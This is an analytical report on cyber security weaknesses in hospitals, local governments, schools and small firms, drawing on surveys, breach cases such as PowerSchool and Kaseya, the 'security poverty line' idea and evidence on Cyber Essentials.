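Monitoring software can count vulnerable devices without relying on hospitals' assessments of their own security. Claroty (2025), a company that sells security for medical and industrial equipment, analysed 2.25 million connected medical devices at 351 healthcare organizations. It also examined about 647,000 pieces of operational technology, such as the systems that control lifts and refrigerate medicines. The data came from Claroty's clients, so the sample was not random.

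The table shows how the share of organizations affected can give a very different impression from the share of devices affected. The figures are Claroty's, with the operational technology percentage calculated from counts SecurityWeek reported.

| Type of equipment and problem | Share of devices affected | Share of organizations affected |
|---|---|---|
| Medical devices with a known exploited vulnerability | 9% | 99% |
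| Imaging devices with a known exploited vulnerability | 28% | 99% |
| Operational technology with a known exploited vulnerability | 1.8% | 78% |
| Medical devices with a ransomware-linked vulnerability and an insecure connection | 1% | 89% |
| Imaging systems with both of these problems | 8% | 85% |
| Hospital information systems with both of these problems | 20% | 58% |

On average, each organization had about 6,400 medical devices, of which nearly 580 contained a known exploited vulnerability. With this many devices, almost every organization would have at least one vulnerable device, so the 99% figure is a poor measure of how weak a particular hospital is. The average of 580 vulnerable devices is more informative, and fixing that many would take a lot of work.

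Devices with both a ransomware-linked flaw and an insecure connection are much rarer, at about 64 per organization. Claroty calls a connection insecure if the device connects directly to the internet or is reachable through remote-access software below business grade. A properly separated device would not be exposed like this, so these devices are strong evidence of failed separation. 11% of organizations had no such devices. Some may have none only because they are small, but others may have removed or isolated their worst devices, which would show that this is possible.

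Hospital information systems, which mostly run on Windows, hold clinical, administrative and financial records. Of these systems, 20% had both problems, a higher share than for medical devices as a whole and two and a half times the share for imaging systems, which Claroty describes as the riskiest category of device. However, the affected systems were concentrated in 58% of organizations.

Claroty's clients may be safer than the average hospital, since they are large and already pay to monitor their devices. But Claroty sells a remedy for the problem it measures. Its count may also overstate the danger, because a vulnerable device can be hard to attack if the hospital has isolated it well, and attackers may have used the same flaw only on other kinds of equipment.

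It is unclear whether the problem is shrinking. Claroty's 2023 study found a known exploited vulnerability in 23% of medical devices, according to 24x7's *Claroty report reveals healthcare’s cybersecurity vulnerabilities*. The drop to 9% two years later may reflect real progress, or a change in Claroty's clients or device categories.

### Large systems and rural hospitals

Large hospitals do best at watching their networks and responding to attacks. In the smaller of HHS's two surveys, 87% of large hospitals said they had tools to detect suspicious behaviour on individual computers. The middle half of the large organizations had between 33 and 101 full-time security staff, while two of the four small hospitals had only one or two. In the CHIME survey, 87% of all hospitals and 76% of small ones reported having a security team on duty around the clock, though some of these teams may belong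 to outside providers.

Email is another strength. About 99% of the hospitals in the CHIME survey had basic filters for spam and phishing. Low and Walker also found strong email protection. They found that organizations were better at responding to incidents than at preventing them, but better at the immediate response than at carrying out their plans for a full recovery.

These strengths can be weaker in practice than they look on paper. Hospitals told HHS that their monitoring teams lacked money and staff, and HHS noted that warnings about new threats help little if a hospital cannot quickly isolate or update the systems at risk. Only 53% of hospitals had a documented plan for dealing with the flaws their scans found.

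Assessments that Microsoft has funded since 2024 give better evidence on rural hospitals, because outside security firms carried them out. Laura Kreofsky, who leads the programme, described about 430 of them on the American Hospital Association podcast *Cyber Strong, AI Ready*. The firms asked several questions about each of ten basic security goals set by HHS, and a score of roughly 75% to 80% counted as a pass. For six of the ten goals, fewer than half the hospitals passed. The pass rate reached 70% only for two-factor authentication. The weakest areas were encryption, security requirements for suppliers, and keeping administrator accounts separate from ordinary ones. Kreofsky linked the results to staffing, since a rural hospital may have one or two IT workers who also do other jobs.

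Two trade publications reported more detailed results from the first 250 or so assessments. According to TechTarget, only 29% of the hospitals adequately separated administrator accounts from ordinary ones. Teiss' *Microsoft* reports 43% for regular vulnerability scans or timely patching. The table shows these results beside the HHS analysis.

| Practice | Hospitals in the HHS analysis (self-reported) | Rural hospitals (assessed by outside firms) |
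|---|---|---|
| Two-factor authentication | More than 90% use it | About 70% passed |
| Control of administrator accounts | More than 80% have a programme for managing privileged access | 29% adequately separate these accounts from ordinary ones |
| Finding and fixing flaws | 89% scan at least every three months | 43% scan regularly or patch in time |

The table probably exaggerates the effect of being rural, because outside assessors examined only the rural hospitals, and large hospitals might also do worse under inspection. In addition, the rural hospitals volunteered, and Microsoft sells products that would close many of the gaps. But the low scores fit what larger hospitals told HHS. Some worried about connecting their networks to those of affiliates, especially small rural hospitals, where they said old systems were more common.

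A small hospital can have thousands of computers. *The rural hospital cybersecurity landscape* (Burchfield, Clark and Kreofsky, 2025) describes a 2020 ransomware attack on a 90-bed hospital in Oregon, 72 miles from the next nearest hospital. The attack disrupted clinical work for 28 days, and the hospital had to rebuild or replace 2,500 computers. Entering its paper notes into the system took six months. Microsoft later offered rural hospitals free extended updates for Windows 10, but the National Rural Health Association's *700 rural hospitals and counting* (2025) gives a limit of 250 devices per hospital. That would cover a tenth of the computers the Oregon hospital had to rebuild or replace, and the free period was due to end on October 14, 2026.

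Most of these comparisons come from the United States, where hospitals vary greatly in wealth and ownership. The gap between large and small hospitals may differ in a public system such as Britain's National Health Service, where central bodies can set common rules and pay for upgrades.

### Whether attackers get in through medical devices

HHS found little evidence that attackers usually start with old equipment such as scanners. It concluded from breach data and intelligence about attackers that medical devices had not typically been exploited to disrupt clinical operations, and hospitals mentioned only a few isolated cases. HHS found that most successful attacks relied on a single password stolen through phishing.

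Microsoft's data show a similar pattern. Burchfield and colleagues report that 93% of the malicious activity at 13 hospital systems involved phishing or ransomware, and that most of it arrived by email. But Microsoft supplies email and office software, so it is more likely to notice these attacks than an attack on an infusion pump.

The lack of recorded attacks through medical devices may partly reflect poor detection. Many devices do not allow hospitals to install the software that detects intruders on ordinary computers. An attacker could enter through a scanner and go unnoticed until moving to an office computer, and investigators might then conclude that the attack began there.

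RunSafe Security, a vendor, more recently surveyed 551 healthcare professionals in the US, the UK and Germany. According to 24x7's *Hospitals reject more medical devices, cybersecurity index finds*, about 24% of organizations reported attacks or exploited flaws that involved medical devices, and 80% of those incidents disrupted patient care. This implies that about 19% of organizations had such a disruption. These findings don't contradict HHS, because an attack can involve a device even if the attacker didn't get in through it. For example, ransomware that spreads from an office computer to a scanner would presumably count as involving a device.

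HHS describes an attack that shows how much this difference matters. In October 2020, ransomware infected more than 5,000 computers at a university health network in the northeastern United States, which shut down 1,300 servers. The network went without email for 25 days and without imaging for 40. A scanner is of little use when the systems that store and display its images are down, so the loss of imaging alone does not show that the attack began with a scanner.

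Old devices may still be a warning sign about a hospital's other systems, since a hospital that can't afford to replace its scanners may also be slow to update its servers or review its accounts. This is consistent with Sophos' *The state of ransomware in healthcare 2025*, a survey of healthcare organizations hit by ransomware, in which 42% blamed a lack of people or capacity and 41% blamed security gaps they already knew about. Either problem could leave a stolen password working on the hospital's email as easily as it could leave an old scanner unprotected.

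## Local governments and schools

Like rural hospitals, local governments and schools have few IT staff and little money to replace old equipment. Local governments also run many unrelated services, such as police dispatch, courts, building permits, tax collection and water billing. If these services share a network or a login system, one intruder can stop several at once.

In 2018, ransomware paralysed Atlanta's courts, utility billing and public safety systems. ITIF's *Improving State and Local Government Cybersecurity* (2026), a report from a US think tank on technology policy, puts the recovery cost at about $17 million. The attackers had demanded about $55,000, which Atlanta did not pay. Baltimore refused a demand for $76,000 and spent between $10 million and $18 million on recovery. In both cities, the recovery cost presumably depended more on how many systems staff had to rebuild than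 on the size of the ransom.

A small town has fewer services to disrupt, but some of them are essential. In 2024 a Russian state-backed group attacked water and waste treatment facilities in two American towns of just over 5,000 people each.

Elected politicians set or influence most of these budgets, and security work is easy to postpone. A council that replaces a working tax system spends money that could have repaired roads, and residents may notice nothing if the project goes well. The Center for Internet Security, a non-profit that helps US state and local bodies with security, reports that 68% of them lack the budget for their major security priorities (*New MS-ISAC Report Reveals Growing Cyber Threats to Local Infrastructure*, 2025). At the state level, 16% of security chiefs reported budget reductions in 2026, compared with none in 2024 (StateTech, 2026).

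Specialist staff are scarce too. In StateScoop's *Local governments need more cyber funding, report finds*, Tyler Scarlotta of the Center describes city and county offices where a single IT or security employee handles many daily tasks. That employee has little time left to write or test procedures.

Public bodies that do the same job also tend to buy the same software. In 2023 an attacker exploited a previously unknown flaw in MOVEit, a widely used file transfer tool, and exposed data from more than 2,700 organizations, including several American state agencies. States also share data and systems with counties, cities and public colleges (Deloitte, 2026), so a weakness in one network can affect the others.

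### How American governments rate themselves

Much of the evidence on American local governments comes from the Nationwide Cybersecurity Review, a yearly self-assessment that the Center for Internet Security runs for state, local, tribal and territorial governments. According to the Center's *Nationwide Cybersecurity Review* (2025), 4,151 organizations completed the 2024 round between October 2024 and February 2025, and 3,538 of them (85%) were local. Participation rose from 3,267 in 2021 to 4,210 in 2023, then fell slightly in 2024. Participants score their security work from 1 to 7, and the Center recommends aiming for 5.

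States do slightly better than local governments. In the 2023 round, 46% of state governments met the Center's benchmark, compared with 35% of local ones. StateScoop reports that the researchers attributed the gap partly to states' larger technology budgets.

The two groups overlap a good deal, so a well-run local government can easily be ahead of a state one. In a randomly chosen pair of one state and one local participant, only the state participant would meet the benchmark about 30% of the time (0.46 × 0.65), and only the local one about 19% of the time (0.35 × 0.54). In the remaining half of cases, both would meet it or neither would.

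Local participants scored just over 4 on average, and 60% fell short of the recommended 5, according to Springbrook Software, a vendor that sells to local governments. These figures appear to be from the 2022 round, because Springbrook's participant count matches that round's. In 2023, most state-level organizations scored 4 or higher. Local governments varied widely that year, with 35% meeting the recommended level, 30% either doing no security work or relying on informal, ad hoc processes, and about 35% in between.

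These figures imply that the share of local governments meeting the benchmark fell from 40% to 35% in a year. Yet the Center for Internet Security's *Nationwide Cybersecurity Review Sees Record Participation, Highlights Key Challenges* (2024) reports that returning participants improved by 4%. Both can be true because participation rose by 14% that year and first-timers tend to score lower. Repeat participants scored 23% higher than first-timers, and those who had taken part for nine years scored 41% higher.

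The Center credits some of the improvement among returning participants to a clearer view of their own weaknesses and to the support it offers. That is plausible, but a council organized enough to complete the assessment nine years in a row was probably already better run than most.

The review is anonymous, so participants have less reason to overstate their security. However, they are not a random sample. The Center for Internet Security's *Nationwide Cybersecurity Review (NCSR)* explains that completing the review satisfies a requirement of a federal security grant, so organizations that want the grant have a reason to take part. The United States has roughly 90,000 local governments, including school districts and other special districts, so the great majority do not appear in the results. A village with one part-time clerk is probably less likely to take part than a large county, and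 its security may well be worse.

Self-assessments also miss problems that nobody has noticed. *Cyberattacks at the Grass Roots* (Mateczun, Finin and colleagues, 2019) analysed the first national survey of cyber security in American local governments. Nearly half of the governments reported being attacked at least daily, but a third did not know whether they were under attack. The survey is old, and monitoring may have improved since.

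Recorded ransomware attacks are few compared with the number of governments. ITIF cites 525 attacks on federal, state and local government bodies between 2018 and 2024, or 75 a year. Even if each had hit a different local government, fewer than one in a thousand would have been attacked in a typical year. The true rate is surely higher, because many attacks never become public. ITIF also describes attacks on smaller municipalities as near-daily, which is inconsistent with the count of 525 unless many attacks go unrecorded or the description includes less serious ones.

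Larger governments get hit too. Nevada's state government suffered a ransomware attack in August 2025 that lasted 28 days, as Cybersecurity Dive reported.

### Old systems in Britain's central departments

Britain's central government departments are far larger than any town council, and the country depends on their services, but many of their systems are old. The National Audit Office reported that departments were using at least 228 legacy systems in March 2024. Departments rated 63 of these red, meaning operational and security problems were both likely and potentially serious. Departments had no fully funded plan to fix the problems in 120 of the 228 systems (53%).

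The count of 228 systems does not show what share of government technology is old, because it comes without a total. The systems may also vary widely in size, from a small database to one that pays benefits to millions of people. Spending gives a better idea of the scale. The government estimated that keeping legacy systems running took nearly half of the £4.7 billion it spent on IT in 2019.

Newer systems also had serious weaknesses. The first GovAssure checks, which left out legacy systems, found that several basic controls were poorly developed, including tracking equipment, monitoring for intruders and planning how to respond to an attack. Officials told ministers that the risk to government was extremely high.

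A small council would recognise some of the causes. In 2023–24, one in three cyber security roles in central government was vacant or filled by a temporary worker, and in several departments more than half of the security team's posts were vacant. Departments blamed the salaries they could offer and slow civil service recruitment. Some had also made large cuts to their security programmes since January 2023 to pay for other priorities.

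The audit office said that under-investment in technology and security made a 2023 attack on the British Library more severe. A year later, staff were still rebuilding the library's research services and IT systems. The library put the direct cost at £600,000 by March 2024.

The audit examined how well central government oversees the wider public sector, though not councils themselves, and found that oversight was insufficient. Departments said they lacked the money, staff and procedures to understand the security of the bodies they were responsible for. A council that does not know how weak its systems are therefore cannot count on a central government department to find out.

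Public bodies account for many of Britain's serious incidents. In the year to August 2021, around 310 of the 777 incidents that the NCSC helped manage involved attacks on the public sector. That figure covers central and local government, the health and emergency services, and the police, so it does not show a separate rate for councils.

### British schools compared with firms

State schools report more security controls than businesses, despite tight budgets. DSIT asked 273 primary schools, 222 secondary schools, 33 further education colleges and 49 universities many of the questions it asked businesses. Further education colleges mainly teach people over 16, usually below degree level. DSIT counted private schools as businesses.

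The table compares each type of institution with firms of roughly similar size. Comparing schools with all businesses would be unfair to the businesses, because most have fewer than ten staff. A primary school might employ 40 people, a secondary school more than 100, and a university several thousand. The figures are percentages, and a dash means that DSIT's main report gives no figure for that size band.

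| Practice or event | Primary schools | Small firms | Secondary schools | Medium firms | Universities | Large firms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-factor authentication | 89 | – | 86 | 79 | 98 | 90 |
| Policy of installing security updates within 14 days | 45 | – | 62 | 56 | 84 | 73 |
| Formal incident response plan | 73 | – | 77 | 57 | 92 | 76 |
| Formal policy on cyber security risks | 83 | 52 | 90 | 75 | 90 or more | 89 |
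| Business continuity plan that covers cyber security | 74 | 44 | 80 | 73 | 86 | 85 |
| Staff training in the past year | 72 | 33 | 77 | 54 | 92 | 84 |
| Review of risks from immediate suppliers | 42 | 22 | 47 | 30 | 80 | 48 |
| External cyber security provider | 77 | 64 | 54 | 70 | 51 | 42 |
| Reported a breach or attack | 49 | 46 | 73 | 65 | 98 | 69 |

Primary schools are more than twice as likely as small firms to have trained their staff. At least 95% of primary and secondary schools also have basic technical controls such as firewalls, malware protection, restricted administrator rights and security settings on their own devices. Some of the smaller gaps in the table may be due to chance, since the margin of error is up to 6.4 percentage points for secondary schools and larger for universities.

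Outside pressure probably explains part of the schools' lead. A state school answers to governors and public authorities, who can ask to see its security policy, while the owner of a 30-person building firm may never be asked for one. In Northern Ireland, a central service also provides most of the schools' IT, so a school there can have good controls without choosing them itself.

Updates are the main technical weakness. Only 45% of primary schools have a policy of installing security updates within 14 days, although that is above the 34% for all businesses. Among colleges, the share fell from 90% to 73% in a year, but the samples of 52 and 33 colleges are too small to establish a trend.

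Staff accounts in DSIT's follow-up interviews were less reassuring than the figures in the table. One university's IT team had shrunk from five people to one. That person knew the university should be patching more but said there was "nobody there to do it". Someone at a primary school could not justify throwing out old machines that could still be upgraded, although new ones would have been more secure. The IT specialist at another primary school said, "Cyber security as such in the school is me." That school had no policy titled cyber security.

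Audits may miss such problems. Among primary schools that had carried out a vulnerability audit, 73% said it covered whether the school had a cyber security strategy. That check does not show whether the school has updated its server.

The survey also allows a rough comparison of harm. Multiplying the share of institutions that reported a breach or attack by the share of those institutions that suffered a negative outcome, such as losing access to files, gives the share of all institutions that suffered such an outcome.

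| Type of organization | Reported a breach or attack | Negative outcome, among those reporting | Negative outcome, among all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary schools | 49% | 13% | 6% |
| Secondary schools | 73% | 20% | 15% |
| Colleges and universities | 94% | 49% | 46% |
| All businesses | 43% | 19% | 8% |

Primary schools do slightly better than businesses overall, while secondary schools are close to large firms, for which the same calculation gives 13%. Secondary schools therefore do not suffer fewer harmful attacks than firms, despite having better controls. They might do much worse without those controls, because a secondary school may have a thousand pupils using its systems. Of the secondary schools that reported a breach or attack, 10% said that students had accessed files or networks without permission, compared with 1% of primary schools.

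### Why universities report so many attacks

Universities report more controls and many more attacks than large firms. Almost every university in the survey had identified a breach or attack, and 29% reported one at least weekly.

Good detection explains some of this. About 96% of universities use security monitoring tools, compared with 32% of all businesses, and 92% use threat intelligence (information about attackers and their methods), compared with 11% of all businesses.

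Detection cannot be the whole explanation, because nearly half of the colleges and universities that reported an attack also suffered a negative outcome, compared with 19% of businesses. If colleges and universities were merely counting more trivial attempts, their share should be lower than that of businesses. In 23% of cases, attackers used compromised accounts or systems for illicit purposes. Attacks that knock services offline affected 49% of the colleges and universities that reported an attack, but only 6% of such businesses. Ransomware affected 14% of the colleges and universities that reported an attack, or about eleven institutions. Those eleven are about 13% of all colleges and universities in the survey, compared with 7% of large firms, though both figures rest on few cases.

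A university is also harder to close off than a company. Thousands of students arrive each year with their own laptops and phones, and only 20% of universities block access from devices they don't own, compared with 66% of businesses. Finance, personnel and student records departments may also operate with little central control. One university deleted about 150,000 alumni accounts that nobody had used for several years, after attackers had used some alumni accounts in attacks.

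Some of this openness is necessary for teaching and research, so a university cannot copy all of a bank's rules. But it can separate student devices from its payroll system and close accounts when people leave. Encryption would also help, since 49% of universities said they held personal data on staff or students without encrypting it, anonymizing it or using similar protections.

### What the American school figures count

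The Center for Internet Security's *2025 CIS MS-ISAC K-12 Cybersecurity Report* (2025) gives the best-known recent figure on American schools: 82% suffered a cyber incident within 18 months. The report covers more than 5,000 schools and districts, from kindergarten through high school. Between July 2023 and December 2024, the Center observed about 14,000 security events and confirmed 9,300 incidents, an average of a little over one incident per organization a year.

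The 82% is the share of "reporting" organizations that experienced "cyber threat impacts". News coverage often left out the word "reporting", as when Cybersecurity Dive wrote that 82% of K-12 schools had experienced an incident. The share among all districts would be lower if districts with problems were more likely to report, but it could be higher if many districts failed to notice attacks.

According to THE Journal's *CIS Study Finds 82% of K-12 Organizations Experienced Cyber Threat Impacts* (2025), the Center's pooled data included answers to the Nationwide Cybersecurity Review, feedback from members, reports to its monitoring team, and cases in which its staff helped a victim. A district that uses the Center's monitoring service is likely to have more recorded events than one that monitors nothing, even if attackers target both equally.

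The Center's public summary separates events from confirmed incidents but sets no minimum level of harm for an incident. The threats it lists range from ransomware and data breaches to malvertising, the most common route for malware, in which a deceptive online ad leads someone to malicious software or a fraudulent website. An infected laptop that a technician cleans in an hour might therefore count as an incident, just like an attack that closes a district for a week. The total is also uncertain, because the download page for the same report, the Center for Internet Security's *2025 CIS MS-ISAC K-12 State of Cybersecurity Report* (2025), gives 8,100 confirmed incidents.

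These problems rule out a direct comparison with British schools. DSIT drew random samples, asked about a twelve-month period and counted failed attempts that schools had noticed. The Center's figures cover eighteen months and rely on whatever data its members and services supplied. They show that attacks on American schools are common, but not that these schools are attacked more often than British ones or than firms of similar size.

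Evidence on American schools' controls is older and less favourable than DSIT's evidence on British schools. The Center for Internet Security's *K-12 Orgs Concerned about Security Budget, Threats* reports that school districts lagged behind other sectors in the 2021 Nationwide Cybersecurity Review. They did better at controlling access than at keeping logs or defending against malware. British schools' near-universal malware protection may reflect a real difference, but DSIT asked whether a control existed, while the American review asked how mature it was. A school with basic antivirus software could do well on the first question and badly on the second.

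### The PowerSchool breach

PowerSchool is an American company whose software stores pupils' records, including grades, attendance and contact details. In December 2024 an intruder used a stolen password to enter its customer support portal and copied records belonging to school districts across the country. ITIF reports that the breach affected 62 million students and 9.6 million teachers, though elsewhere in the same report it gives the number of teachers as more than 10 million.

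If an intruder breaks into PowerSchool, a customer district that installs every update promptly, requires two-factor authentication and pays people to watch its network is almost as likely to lose its records as one that does none of this. The intruder gets in through the supplier, which bypasses both districts' firewalls and sign-in rules, and the first district's security team may see nothing unusual on its own network.

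Districts could still have limited their losses by deleting old records and never collecting sensitive details they did not need. American public schools have about 50 million pupils at any one time, so with a total of 62 million, many of the records probably belonged to former students. In Chicago, too, hackers who got into a technology vendor's server reached data on current and some former students, according to Route Fifty's *82% of schools suffered recent cyber breaches, report says* (2025).

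Districts could also have asked PowerSchool how it protected its support portal. That would have been more useful than checking their own laptops again, but many schools lack the time or knowledge to ask. In DSIT's British survey, 21% of primary schools said security was not a major concern when buying software because they used large or established companies. Someone at one primary school said of suppliers, "I don't ask them to have anything except a pleasant telephone manner."

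An organization that asks suppliers about their security may still get answers that are false or become outdated. Staff at one university told DSIT that they ask suppliers about security but do not audit the replies. Another university checks suppliers thoroughly at the start of a contract but monitors them less well afterwards. A small district also has little bargaining power over a company that serves much of the country.

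Breaches at suppliers rose from 4% of reported school breaches in 2023 to 32% in 2025, according to Whiteboard Advisors, an education consultancy. The increase may overstate how much more often attackers break into suppliers, because a single break-in can be counted hundreds of times if hundreds of districts each report it.

An attack on a shared supplier can also stop services. In June 2024, an attack on a pathology provider for hospitals in south-east London led two NHS trusts to postpone 10,152 outpatient appointments and 1,710 planned procedures, according to the National Audit Office.

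A shared supplier can be safer for each district than running its own student records system, even though it creates a much larger target. Suppose 1,000 districts each ran their own system and had a 2% chance of losing their records in a year. On average, 20 districts would lose them annually. If all of them moved to one supplier with a 0.5% annual chance of a breach that exposed every customer, the average would fall to five. But most years would have no losses, and in about one year in 200, all 1,000 districts would lose their records together.

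## Why weak organizations stay weak and whether help reaches them

Wendy Nather, a security specialist who had worked for an investment bank and the Texas Education Agency, coined the term "security poverty line" for the level of money, staff and influence below which an organization cannot protect itself adequately. A school district that cannot get a clear answer from its records supplier, for example, lacks influence as well as money.

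### The security poverty line

In *security poverty line and junk food* (2011), a post on her blog Idoneous Security, Nather answers people who blamed weak security on attitude by describing how one shortage leads to another. An organization with little money for IT has no specialists, or has one person who is too busy fixing things and installing new systems to maintain the old ones. It runs everything on the same old hardware until the hardware breaks. Whoever agrees to help with administration leaves shortcuts behind to make the work easier. When someone proposes a replacement, untangling the old systems can double the cost of the move, so the organization is likely to put it off again.

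She also looked at what an organization could buy for $2,000, which many would struggle to justify spending on security. It bought mostly the oldest and least effective products: firewalls, antivirus software, and a scanner to find flaws that the buyer couldn't afford to fix. It didn't cover monitoring. Her price survey was rough, but DSIT's latest survey shows a similar pattern in Britain, where many more firms have firewalls than monitoring.

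*The Security Bottom Line* (2019), published by Cisco, the US network company where Nather then worked, lists four things an organization needs: budget, expertise, capability and influence. Budget pays for tools and staff, and expertise means having people who know what to buy and how to run it. Capability is the power to make changes. A council may know that it should divide its network, for example, but be unable to do so because the network belongs to several contractors. Influence is the power to make suppliers and partners change their own practices. Having one of these doesn't make up for lacking another. Joe Levy of the security vendor Sophos says in *The Cybersecurity Poverty Line* that money without expertise buys "a shelf of unused tools".

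A Cisco survey of about 80 security professionals suggests that an organization's influence over its suppliers grows with its size and security spending. Among organizations that spent at least $1 million a year on security, 38% could always add security terms to a supplier's contract, compared with 17% of those that spent less than $250,000. Among organizations with 10,000 or more staff, 86% heard about flaws from the affected supplier before the public did, compared with 60% of those with fewer than 1,000. The groups are small, so the exact percentages mean little, but the pattern is plausible because suppliers have an obvious reason to pay more attention to their biggest customers.

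### What security costs per employee

Some security costs are nearly the same for small and large organizations. Suppose a monitoring service costs £30,000 a year and a specialist's salary is £60,000. The table shows these invented but reasonable costs per employee at two firms.

| Yearly cost | Total | Per employee, firm of 30 | Per employee, firm of 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring service | £30,000 | £1,000 | £10 |
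| One specialist | £60,000 | £2,000 | £20 |
| Both | £90,000 | £3,000 | £30 |

If each employee brings in £100,000 of revenue, the small firm would spend 3% of its revenue on these two items and the large firm 0.03%. For comparison, large American hospitals in the HHS analysis mostly spent between 0.07% and 0.75% of revenue on all their security.

The example understates the large firm's costs, because a large firm has more to monitor and would need more than one specialist. But even if it spent ten times as much on both items, it would pay £300 per employee, a tenth of what the small firm pays.

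One specialist can't watch a network around the clock either. A week has 168 hours, so a firm whose staff each work 37.5 hours a week needs four and a half people to keep one on duty at all times, and at least five to cover holidays. Five salaries cost £300,000, or £10,000 per employee at the 30-person firm.

Percentage-based rules of thumb for security budgets hide how little small organizations have to spend. Cisco compares a bank that spends 10% of a billion-dollar IT budget on security with a start-up that spends 10% of a $50,000 budget. The start-up has $5,000, which would not pay for a part-time specialist.

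### Harm to other people and "tech on the cheap"

Some organizations could pay for better security but have little reason to, because most of the harm from an attack falls on other people. Suppose a clinic can cut its yearly chance of a serious attack from 5% to 1% by spending £20,000 a year. An attack would cost the clinic £300,000 and its patients the equivalent of £700,000 in delayed treatment and exposed records. The spending saves the clinic an average of £12,000 a year (0.04 × £300,000), which leaves it £8,000 worse off. If the harm to patients is included, the spending saves an average of £40,000 a year, twice what it costs.

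The patients cannot easily correct this, because they don't set the clinic's budget and can't see how well it protects their records. The same is true of pupils whose school picks a careless supplier, and of a small firm's customers. An attack often costs the firm itself little. The median cost in DSIT's survey was under £600 even among firms that suffered a negative outcome, so an owner who delays security work may be making a sensible choice for the firm.

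Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, complained more broadly about underinvestment when he launched the agency's 2026 annual review. "For decades, we have collectively got away with doing tech on the cheap," he said (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). He meant that organizations save money by running end-of-life systems and delaying upgrades. According to the review, even attackers linked to foreign states often got in through flaws that the victim could have patched in time.

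Engineers call the result technical debt. In *Preparing for a ‘vulnerability patch wave’* (2026), Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, defines it as a backlog of technical problems that builds up when organizations put short-term gains ahead of resilience. They spend less now but more later, when they have to fix the problems. Horne argues that AI has made those fixes due sooner, because attackers can now find and exploit old flaws on a far larger scale than before.

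Horne concedes, with the phrase "got away with," that the saving often paid off. Leaving old flaws unfixed was a reasonable gamble for many firms while attackers had too little time to look for most of them. It becomes a bad gamble only if AI makes those flaws more likely to be found. Horne's complaint also fits some organizations better than others. A profitable manufacturer that delayed its upgrades can respond to a warning by paying for them, but a rural hospital that loses money every year can't, however well its board understands the danger.

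Whitehouse has also argued that commercial incentives to make and adopt secure products are too weak. The British government plans to consult on making technology companies liable for breaches that their insecure products cause. Liability would put the cost of a breach on the supplier, which can fix a flaw once for all its customers. It wouldn't help a hospital that fails to install the fix or whose supplier has gone out of business.

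### Managed service providers

Small firms can reduce the fixed cost by sharing it. If a hundred firms with 30 employees each shared the £90,000 monitoring service and specialist from the example, each firm would pay £900 a year, or £30 per employee. The specialist would have only about two working days a year for each firm, but that is much more than most of them could otherwise afford.

A managed service provider can improve security for many organizations at once. When it learns to configure email accounts safely, it can do so for every client that same week. It can also install updates overnight that clients would have forgotten. About half of British firms told DSIT that they have an outside security provider, so persuading a few thousand providers to raise their standards may do more good than writing to a million firms.

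The provider needs administrator access to do this work, and an intruder who takes over its tools inherits that access. In July 2021, criminals exploited flaws in remote management software made by Kaseya, a US company. Kaseya estimated that ransomware spread through about 60 of its customers, mostly service providers, to as many as 1,500 businesses. A break-in at a service provider can stop its clients' computers from working, whereas one at a company that stores records, such as PowerSchool, exposes data. The provider's clients also have trouble getting help, because the one company they would call is handling hundreds of emergencies at once.

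Clients also find it hard to tell a good provider from a bad one. Levy compares security to a "market for lemons", economists' term for one where buyers can't judge quality, so sellers of good products struggle to charge more. A dentist who sees no sign of trouble may have an excellent provider or one that does nothing. Nather worries that such clients also hand over decisions they should make themselves, such as how many days the practice could survive without its records. During an attack, outside experts still need somebody who knows which systems matter most.

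### Whether a small firm has less to defend

A ten-person firm with managed laptops and cloud services may need very little of this. The cloud company patches the servers, and the laptops update automatically. A bank that has bought other banks for forty years has to protect every system it inherited, including some that nobody fully understands. On this view, the security poverty line is misleading if people take it to mean that small firms are insecure and large ones are safe.

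Nather and Levy agree with much of this. In the Cisco report, Nather says an organization spending millions can still do badly, while one with a small budget may have all the defences it needs. Levy writes that some 200-person manufacturers are above the line. Some global companies are below it, he writes, because their security has not kept pace with their acquisitions and technical debt.

Some evidence suggests that mid-sized organizations find security hardest to afford. In a Cisco survey, only 7% of organizations with 1,000 to 9,999 employees said they could afford all of the minimum security they needed, compared with 19% of those with 250 to 999 and 18% of the largest. A passage quoted in Schneier on Security's *All Those Companies that Can't Afford Dedicated Security* describes a similar "no-man's land" of companies with a couple of hundred to a couple of thousand staff, which have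 data worth stealing but no dedicated security team.

Cisco's result is weak evidence, because 7% of one group in a survey of 80 people is two or three organizations. The smaller organizations may also have set a lower minimum. Nather herself wondered whether they felt safe because they thought they were less of a target. Cisco's size groups start at 250 employees, so they leave out almost all of the small firms that the objection is about.

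Arithmetic supports the objection for unpatched machines. If a firm has 12 devices and each has a 5% chance of lacking an important update, there is a 54% chance (0.95¹²) that none of them lacks one. A bank with 50,000 devices and a failure rate of only 0.5% would have about 250 unpatched devices. Large organizations like this bank report attacks at a higher rate in surveys, which is consistent with this, although size also affects how often criminals target an organization and how many attacks it notices.

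The objection is weaker for accounts. A firm that keeps everything in the cloud depends on its sign-in, and only 43% of micro firms use two-factor authentication. One stolen password could open the firm's email, invoices and customer files. At a bank, an intruder would usually need to take more steps after stealing a password, while staff monitored for intrusions. The ten-person firm can be safer than a bank, but only if someone, often an outside provider, has turned on the right settings.

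### Whether Cyber Essentials reduces harm

Cyber Essentials offers cheap help with these basic failures, and insurance data suggest that certified firms suffer less harm. Pye Tait Consulting's *Cyber Essentials Scheme Impact Evaluation* (2024), commissioned by the British government, cites 2022 data showing 80% fewer claims among certified organizations than among uncertified ones with the same insurance policy. The later, better-known figure of 92% comes from the provider of the free insurance that accompanies a certificate, as Anne W, the NCSC's head of industry assurance, explains in *A decade of Cyber Essentials*.

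Firms that choose to get certified may have been safer already. Suppose certification has no effect, and careful firms make 1 claim per 1,000 firms a year while careless firms make 15. If all certified firms and 20% of uncertified firms are careful, uncertified firms average 12.2 claims per 1,000 (0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 15), so certified firms still make 92% fewer claims.

Pye Tait Consulting found signs of such selection. Certified organizations thought it highly likely that they would have adopted the controls anyway, and the evaluators suggest that these organizations may be more predisposed to security, or overconfident. But selection can explain the whole gap only if careful firms are far safer than careless ones, as in the example, and the five controls are the obvious candidate for what makes them safer. The insurance figures are therefore better evidence that the controls work than that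 certification itself does.

A technical test supports the same conclusion. In 2015, researchers examined a set of flaws that an attacker could exploit from the internet. The Cyber Essentials controls mitigated 99% of them, and none were mitigated without the controls. The test shows what the controls can do when an organization applies them properly, but not how many organizations still apply them six months after the assessment.

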